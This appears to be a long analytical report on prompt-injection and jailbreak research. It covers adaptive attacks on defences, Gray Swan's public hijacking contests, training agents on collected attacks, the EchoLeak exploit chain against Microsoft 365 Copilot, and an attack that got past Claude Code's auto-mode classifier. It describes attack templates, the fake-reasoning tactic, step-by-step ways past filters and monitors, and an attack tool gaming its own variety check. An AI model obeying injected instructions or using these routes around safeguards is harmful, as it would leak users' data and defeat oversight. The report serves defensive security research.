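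The fixed attack had one try in each scenario and the search had hundreds, so the table mixes the effect of adapting with the effect of trying again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) separated the two effects on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model well below human level. A fixed list of harmful requests succeeded 34.0% of the time with no defence and 9.7% of the time with a layered defence, which hardens the prompt and then has the model review its own answer. When a second language model could rewrite its attack up to ten times, these rates rose to 74.3% and 45.0%.

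They then hid the target's replies from the attacking model and told it only that its last attempt had failed. On a sample of 100 requests, it still succeeded on 70 with no defence and on 41 with the layered defence. Most of the rise on this model therefore came from trying again with new wording, and reading the replies added little. With no defence, the success rate was still below the 98% that ten independent tries would give, which again suggests that some requests are harder than others.

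### The contest

Over 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for first place. Each of the 40 challenges had a model, an office task and an order that contestants had to trick the agent into following. Contestants typed their attacks into a web page and watched what the agent did. They didn't know which model they were attacking, or whether it had a defence.

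The human contestants broke every scenario, while the fixed attack broke none. The search broke 69% of the 29 scenarios it attempted. The contestants' 100% counts a scenario as broken if any one of them broke it, which favours them. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done considerably better.

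Single submissions succeeded far less often. With a defence in place, between 0.2% and 1.3% worked against GPT-5 Mini, and between 0.3% and 43.7% worked against the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 43.7% was for Spotlighting, and was higher than the 28.8% for the same task with no defence. Different people, with different amounts of practice, may have attempted the two versions, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that Spotlighting helps attackers.

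### Whether the attackers had unfair advantages

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works, not how many resources it takes to break. That is their reply to the possible objection that few real attackers have the resources of three leading AI companies. They accept defences that rely on a computation being difficult, as ciphers do, but not those that a cluster of ordinary processors could break in a day.

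The attacks also required few resources. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took between 13 and 46 tries, depending on the defence. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacking model and its target together on a single consumer graphics card. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, found that an attack took about eight seconds on average, and most defences in one of its tests fell within an average of two rounds of revision.

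A better objection is that some of the attackers had more access than an outsider attacking a commercial product would have. The trained attacker's score depended on the probabilities that the target gave to particular words, which many commercial services don't reveal, and the search could see how confident each filter was. The MELON result also suggests that knowledge of the defence matters. But the contestants had no such access and still beat every challenge.

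### Whether the targets were too weak

Many of the twelve defences are academic prototypes, and their developers had tested several on small models. But Model Armor is a commercial product, and the team also attacked GPT-5 Mini, a commercial model that OpenAI had already trained to resist such orders. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without an added defence and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have raised these figures to the level of the other models, but they didn't test this.

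Newer models are harder to attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used a language model to attack agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much more capable than the targets of 2025. The first attempt succeeded in at most 1% of cases. After 15 rounds in which the attacker could react to the agent's answers, the success rate was between 8.3% and 19.0%. These rates are far below those of 2025, but a test that stopped after one attempt would still have made the agents look almost completely secure. Neither study tested the full set of layered safeguards that companies put around their flagship models.

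### Whether a broken defence is still worth having

A defence that fails in most scenarios may still make attacks slower or rarer. Nasr and colleagues call filters a "useful—but limited" component because filters stop careless attackers. In their tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filter PIGuard cut the search's success rate from 100% to 71% and made the median successful attack take three and a half times as many tries. It also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The two prompt-wording defences barely reduced task completion on this model, but they gave almost no protection.

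The layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested stopped about four in ten of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It was the strongest of their defences under both kinds of test, but it also raised the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that Qwen refused from 9.6% to 19.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the attacker's aim. The defence would protect many people from a scam sent to a million inboxes, but an attacker who needs to steal only one password may just have to try a few more times.

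Nasr and colleagues didn't test defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrustworthy. In CaMeL, for example, one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and a second model that can't act reads the outside text. Most of the chosen attacks would certainly have failed, because an instruction in the text can't change the plan. However, such a system can't do tasks in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a strong adaptive test for these defences, in which the attacker knows the rules the system enforces, and describes it as unknown whether the defences would hold.

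In *New prompt injection papers*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) took the results as a reason to limit what an agent can do if someone hijacks it. Nasr and colleagues hoped that harder tests would lead to reliable defences, but Willison did not expect any soon.

### What training on known attacks buys

Meta-SecAlign's training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search's only from 100% to 96%. The median successful search took 37 tries, up from 14. The training stopped most attacks of a familiar kind and made new ones somewhat slower to find, much as training had for the 2022 story filter, but the search still succeeded in almost every scenario.

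Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training on images. Training on a collection of attacks made in advance gave image classifiers little protection. Effective training searched for new attacks against the model's current weights at every stage, as the maximum in the adversarial training formula requires. It still protected only against the types of attack used in the search.

A company can approximate this by running an automated attacker against its own model and training the model on the attacks that succeed. The number of working attacks it finds is the obvious measure of such an attacker, but can be misleading. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a November 2026 report for the news site Help Net Security (Zorz, 2026), describes a study in which this happened.

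### Thousands of copies of the same attack

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, both far below human level. On Qwen, PISmith hijacked 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer 33.39%. The researchers then trained fresh copies of each model on each tool's successful attacks. One training method was reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and the other was imitation of recorded correct actions.

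The researchers tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training. Two of the attacks could revise their text up to about 250 times. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best. The third row is for a new tool that they designed after seeing the first two results.

| Attack tool | Attacks collected (Qwen / Llama) | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Llama, reinforcement | Llama, imitation |
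|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 / 1,671 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 / 1,783 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE's tool | 8,299 / 2,112 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, agents trained on PISmith's larger collection were easier to hijack than agents trained on RL-Hammer's. Only the first difference is large, at 19 tasks against 11. The other three are only one or two tasks out of 40, which could be chance. Zorz adds that the researchers picked these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen model, so the rates apply to tasks with known weaknesses.

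He and colleagues attribute the result to repetition. Both tools learn by reinforcement, with a reward for every successful attack. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning the reward by reusing the trick on other tasks. Each tool has a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. According to RL-Hammer's developers, their tool got round its variety check by switching between upper and lower case, rewording sentences or opening with unrelated material, while using the same trick. Redwood's contractors had developed a similar habit in 2022.

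To measure repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked and grouped the descriptions into a list of tactics. A second model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the tactics explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in its run, although both tools kept collecting attacks.

PIPETTE's tool puts this grade into the reward. Let s be 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let c be the grade for how fully the tactics found so far explain it. The tool earns the usual reward for success plus a bonus in proportion to

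s × (1 − c)

A successful attack that repeats an old trick has c close to 1 and gets almost no bonus. A failed attack gets no bonus, however original it is, which keeps the tool from writing nonsense just to be novel. With this bonus, the score on unfamiliar attacks rose to about 0.6 on Qwen.

The new tool's collection was the largest of the three and produced the most robust agents in every column, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The PISmith result is better evidence that counting successful attacks is a poor way to judge training data. The researchers don't claim that variety explains the whole difference, because the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled tasks. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

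The imitation columns look better than the reinforcement columns partly because an agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. It completed 41.2% with PIPETTE's full training method, which also rewards the agent word by word and has it check whether each planned action serves the user's request.

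### How to read a robustness figure

Suppose r(a) is the success rate of attack a against some defence, T is the set of attacks that the testers tried, and A is the set of all attacks that a real attacker could use. The testers report the left side of

max over a in T of r(a) ≤ max over a in A of r(a)

and the user of the system needs to know the right side. Adding an attack to T can raise the left side but never lower it. A reported attack success rate of 2% therefore means that the best attack succeeds at least 2% of the time, apart from sampling error. It sets no upper limit. Nasr and colleagues accept that experiments can never prove a defence robust, and that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

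The strength of T depends on the number of tries as well as on the method. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared jailbreaks that unfold over several messages and found that some lost much of their success when every method had the same small budget. On one of Bayoumi and colleagues' two models, the defence that was stronger against the fixed list was weaker against the adaptive attacker.

The same caution applies to PIPETTE's best results. On three models, the attacker's search succeeded against the fully trained agents in at most 10% of the 40 tasks. On one of those models, the same search had succeeded 92.5% of the time before training. The attacker was a four-billion-parameter model with about 250 tries, and He and colleagues note that an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

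Stronger attacks succeeded more often against one of the most capable models of 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had teams of AI agents search for injections together, sharing notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target take one particular action unrelated to the user's request. The actions were harmless, so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising danger, and the researchers switched off Google's protections outside the model. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, and in 34% when they had their full budget.

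## Public contests to hijack AI agents

Much of the evidence on injections comes from people competing for prize money, though Kurakin and colleagues used teams of AI agents to search for them. Gray Swan is a security company whose researchers include Andy Zou, lead author of the 2023 paper on GCG. It has run 19 public contests since September 2024, with 147 models as targets, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

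### How an injected instruction takes effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about a village bakery. Someone has added a sentence to the page that asks any AI reading it to finish by recommending the rye bread. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The model replies with a command to open the page. The software around it fetches the page and adds the text, labelled as outside content, to the sequence of tokens that already holds the developer's instructions and the user's request.
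2. The model works out what should come next from everything in the sequence. The sentence about rye bread is an instruction in plain English, and training has made the model likely to follow such instructions.
3. If the label on the page has too little influence, the summary ends by recommending the rye bread. A user who hasn't read the page will take this for the agent's own judgement.

The surrounding software worked as designed at every step. The same steps would apply if the sentence asked the agent to forward the user's emails, so the possible damage depends on what the agent can do. A blanket rule against following instructions in outside content would block many legitimate tasks, such as following a recipe or a program's installation guide.

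In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot that a new policy entitles everyone to a refund, hoping to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker never talks to the model, and the user is usually the victim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising this distinction. Greshake and colleagues were the first to describe the indirect form systematically.

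### The 2025 contest

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a public contest to hijack AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it as the largest of its kind up to then. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for prizes worth $171,800. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants tried to make it break a particular rule, for example by showing one patient another patient's medical records. They didn't know which model they were attacking. AI judges scored the results, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals.

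The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them (3.4%) produced a violation. Every model failed at least once on every type of violation the contest targeted. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-4.5, which were among the best models of early 2025 but still sub-human.

The organisers also measured the share of user sessions in which an attack succeeded. This share was higher than 3.4%, presumably because one session can contain several attempts.

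| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden goal | 7.0% | not tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, and nearly nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action. The comparison wasn't controlled, because contestants chose their own methods and some scenarios were easier than others.

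Gray Swan selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, to see how many attempts each model could withstand. One attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attacks per scenario, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios, and after a hundred, almost every model had. A beginner would need many more attempts, because every attack in the set had already worked against at least one model.

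Zou said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models. Attacks that beat the more robust models transferred best, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks were templates that could be reused by changing only the harmful request. One template caused violations in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Other common methods imitated a message from the developer, the model's own reasoning or the start of a new session.

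More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to break, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its advantage in robustness was not proportional. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed a lot in how often attacks succeeded. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Commercial models differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size or thinking time as controlled experiments can.

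### The contest on indirect injection

Gray Swan held its first contest devoted to indirect injection in the last quarter of 2025 and published the results in March 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Reflection AI released with its model Beam, lists five more rounds up to August 2026.

In the first contest, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email, some edited code, and others operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a file.

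To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without any sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. The user sees a normal-looking list and misses the deadline. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed it.

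After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Both were leading models of 2025, more capable than most of the targets in the spring contest but still sub-human overall.

Attackers can succeed in many scenarios even when very few of their attempts work. With about 12,000 attempts, contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so contestants were still finding successful attacks when the contest ended.

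The link with capability was again weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the result was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate link is still possible.

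Within the Claude family, robustness rose with capability. Attacks succeeded on 1.3% of attempts against Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had different attack success rates, 8.5% and 4.8%, even though both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

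### Attacks that work on many models

After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open Chinese model, and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. The rate was 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This difference overstates the improvement, because some of the attacks had been developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

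Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks also work on weaker models. Contestants could reuse an attack from one model on another during the contest, which may have raised the transfer rates.

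One template, which described the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One contestant wrote all 63 selected attacks that used it. The most successful of the 27 general strategies the researchers identified was to insert fake reasoning that the model might take for its own. It worked on 4.3% of attempts, not much above the overall rate of 3.2%, so the choice of strategy seems to have mattered less than how well the attacker carried it out.

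*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the data, describes such contests as valuable because people keep adapting their attacks, while models become increasingly resistant to fixed sets of known ones. But a few hundred people can think of only so many attacks in a few weeks, so a model that survives a contest may still be vulnerable to others. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes existing ways of looking for weaknesses as a bottleneck because they don't scale, and presents an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find more weaknesses.

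### The record in November 2026

The newest contest on the tracker, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and made 157,308 successful attacks, which Gray Swan calls "breaks". Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). OpenAI had published its safety report on Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), three weeks before the contest. The label "sub-human" is only partly true of Terra's generation of models.

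| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successful attacks | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Late 2025, indirect injection only | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The last column hardly changes, although the models became far more capable over this period. This doesn't show that robustness stayed the same, because the scenarios, models and rules for success all changed between contests, and the second contest also required most attacks to stay hidden. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so the 2.8% is not a rate for injection alone.

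In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that skilled contestants in the first contest in 2024 could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and some open Chinese models within minutes. He said that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A fall in the success rate could therefore come from weaker attackers as well as from more robust models.

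### Why the attempts are not independent draws

Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in November, about 26%, achieved any break at all. The average participant sent about 1,264 messages. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, the chance that someone who sent that many would fail every time is

(1 − 0.028)^1264

which is less than one in a trillion. For 26% of participants to succeed under that assumption, with everyone sending the same number of messages, each person would have had to send only about 11.

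Participants must therefore have differed greatly in effort, chance of success, or both. Many probably sent a few messages and gave up, and uneven effort alone could explain much of the gap. But their chances also depended heavily on the target, since the rate for Nemotron was 38 times the rate for Terra. Messages in one conversation also depend on each other, since an attacker may send ten to prepare for a single break. And a contestant who finds a template that works can reuse it, as the author of the simulation template did. The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each.

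The 2.8% success rate is an average over attackers of very different skill, so it overstates the chance that a beginner's next message will work and understates the chance for an expert with a tested template.

Repeated attacks on a single model also succeed less often than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong injections. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Evidently, all hundred attempts failed in some cases while an early attempt succeeded in others, much as some harmful requests are harder to jailbreak than others.

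The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 depends on which attacks are used and how successes are counted. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but contestants succeeded in 35% of scenarios. Attacks that had already beaten some model succeeded 2.5% of the time, and those in the benchmark of strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time.

### Developers' own scores

AI companies also publish injection scores for their models, often from a different kind of test. According to the GPT-5.2 safety report, OpenAI tested the model against "known prompt injection attacks", with instructions hidden in tool outputs. Nasr and colleagues showed that success against known attacks is a poor predictor of success against new ones.

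OpenAI later used GPT-Red, which can produce new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. As in the 2025 contest, instructions in outside content were much harder to resist than instructions from a user.

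OpenAI published its report on the next generation, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, on 7 October 2026. 鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives its main figures. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on following higher-ranking instructions when others conflict with them, and 97.13% on resisting indirect injection. The weaker GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI offers to free users, scored 99.79% and 95.80%.

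The newer Sol's indirect score corresponds to an attack success rate of about 2.9%, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's rate rose between generations, from 2.94% to 4.2%. The newer Luna was easier to hijack than the older one if OpenAI kept the test the same, but if the test became harder, Sol improved by more than the drop in its rate.

GPT-6 Sol's 2.9% can't be compared directly with GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% in the November contest, because both the models and the methods of measurement differ. OpenAI measured the average success rate of attacks by a trained automated attacker. Gray Swan divided the number of successful attacks by the number of all messages people sent, including clumsy attempts and messages that only set up a later attack. Gray Swan's method can therefore produce a lower figure even for a less robust model.

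OpenAI's test might also overstate how well its models resist attacks, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train them and to test them. Training may teach a model to resist specifically the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to use, as happened on a smaller scale with Redwood's story filter. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a strong attacker, but a model that scores well against it won't necessarily do as well against an attacker that uses different methods.

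Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because the companies use different tests and a single percentage doesn't show how those tests differ. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used its own tests in 129 browser environments, the attacks from the 2025 contest, and Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to services such as email. The tests also differ in whether they use known attacks or adapt to the model, and in whether the safeguards around the model are switched on.

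The tracker avoids part of this problem by giving every model the same private tests. For example, single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. The tracker has a separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection, now in version 2.0.

However, Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results. It sells security testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks, and AI companies sponsor its contests. It also benefits when companies believe their agents are easy to hijack. In December 2026 it added benchmark results for a version of Nemotron that bears the name of one of its own products, Cygnet. Gray Swan limited the scope for bias by hiding the models' names from contestants and giving the full data from the indirect-injection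 contest to the British and American government institutes.

### From contest results to real attacks

A single success in a contest proves that an attack exists. A contest can also show which models are harder to hijack, provided the models face similar attackers. Dziemian and colleagues had fairly good grounds for ranking models this way, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different people and the order stayed largely the same throughout the contest.

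The frequency of successful attacks in ordinary use is a different quantity. Suppose a company's agents read N pieces of outside content a day, a share m of them contain an injection, and each injection succeeds with average probability p. The expected number of hijackings per day is

N × m × p

If the company's agents process a million items a day, one in every 100,000 items contains an injection, and 0.5% of injections succeed, the company could expect one hijacking every 20 days. If one item in every 1,000 contained an injection, it could expect five a day. Contests can be used to estimate the success rate but not how common injections are, because every attempt in a contest is an attack. Evidence of how often injections occur in actual use has to come from deployed products.

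Even the estimate of p applies only to the contest's conditions. Contestants in the indirect-injection contest saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker rarely knows what the user has asked or which tools the agent has, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

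That claim is too strong if it means that no attacker could do better under the same conditions. The rates are averages over all attempts, including those of beginners, so a skilled attacker could exceed them. The contest also gave the attacker only one turn, which ruled out attacks that build up over several exchanges. However, the organisers had switched off reasoning in most models, which may have made them easier to hijack. When the attacks were rerun on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

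Later contests have moved closer to real use. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened IPI Black, a contest on indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the contest's targets include the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. Contestants have to defeat the product's safeguards as well as the model, although they still work in test environments where a successful attack harms nobody.

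## Deployed assistants hijacked through the content they read

Security researchers have hijacked assistants already on the market. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's emails, documents and chats. It searches them for relevant passages and gives these to a language model along with the user's question. In early 2025 it used a sub-human model from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation. The search covers the inbox, so anyone who can email an employee can get text into the model's input.

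Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished a fix in May, before Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the flaw's official record, CVE-2025-32711, which rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, an attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

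Several safeguards had to fail for the attack to work. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the sequence:

1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. It let through an email that looked like ordinary correspondence.
2. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the search picked up the email along with confidential material. The model followed the instructions in the email and wrote the confidential material into a web address in its answer.
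3. Copilot's software should have removed links to outside sites, but it missed links in a less common format.
4. Browsers load images automatically, so an image link sends its address without a click. A security rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that could pass the request on to the attacker.

Only the second step was the model's mistake. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls it an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from an outsider made the model use data that only the insider should see. The other three steps were failures of the software around the model. If the image rule had worked, the attacker would have needed the user to click a link. If the software had removed every outside link, the data would have stayed inside the company, whatever instructions the email contained.

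The case also shows why several imperfect safeguards can give less protection than they seem to. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances that an attack gets past the classifier, the model's training, the link filter and the image rule. If the safeguards fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of four safeguards, multiplying those chances gives a one in 10,000 chance of getting past all four. But Aim Labs found a way past each safeguard and then combined them. For such an attacker, the chance of getting past each safeguard is close to 1, and so is the chance of getting past all four.

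EchoLeak was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have lost data to it. Microsoft said that no attacker had used the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Before the fix, Copilot's default settings left most of its customers exposed.

STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a later injection flaw in Copilot, from March 2026, with a severity of 7.1. This one required some action by the user. Microsoft has fixed it too and reports no use by attackers.

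### Claude Code and the 0% result

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on the user's computer. In its older default mode, it asks the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused the one request that contained a clearly dangerous command.

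Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's main subscription plans have started in auto mode. In this mode, a language model classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. They counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of passwords.

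| Model and setting | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The ten attempts at each scenario are unlikely to be independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a fixed set of attacks can make a system look far more robust than it is.

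The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack without it, so the classifier had little to stop. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier more rigorously by inserting malicious actions into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these actions at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

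Simon Willison doubted the result as soon as Anthropic published it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted independent confirmation that it stopped prompt injections. He couldn't see how it would stop a malicious software package whose instructions told the agent to run a harmful program as part of normal testing.

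### An attack without a harmful instruction

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has attacked AI agents for years and publishes as wunderwuzzi, designed an attack specifically for auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), posted on 26 August, reported success rates of 60% to 80%. The target, Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, was one of the most capable models available, and the label "sub-human" was only partly true of it.

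The user in the demonstration asks Claude only to summarise a web page. The page offers some encoded records to download, along with a program for decoding them. Claude refuses to run a stranger's program and writes its own decoder instead. Rehberger had planned for this refusal and prepared the download so that running Claude's decoder also runs the attacker's code. This code opens the computer's calculator, a customary way to prove that an attacker could have run anything.

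The page never told Claude to do anything harmful, so a scan for injected instructions had none to find. As Rehberger put it, the attack makes "the malicious path the one worth pursuing". The auto mode classifier evaluates the agent's actions, but downloading, unpacking and decoding the records were all reasonable ways to do the job. The danger came from running an otherwise harmless command among files that an attacker had prepared. The same command would be safe in another folder, and a classifier that receives the command but not the files can't distinguish the two cases.

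*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) explains that the classifier receives the agent's tool calls but not the tools' replies, because a reply could contain an injection aimed at the classifier.

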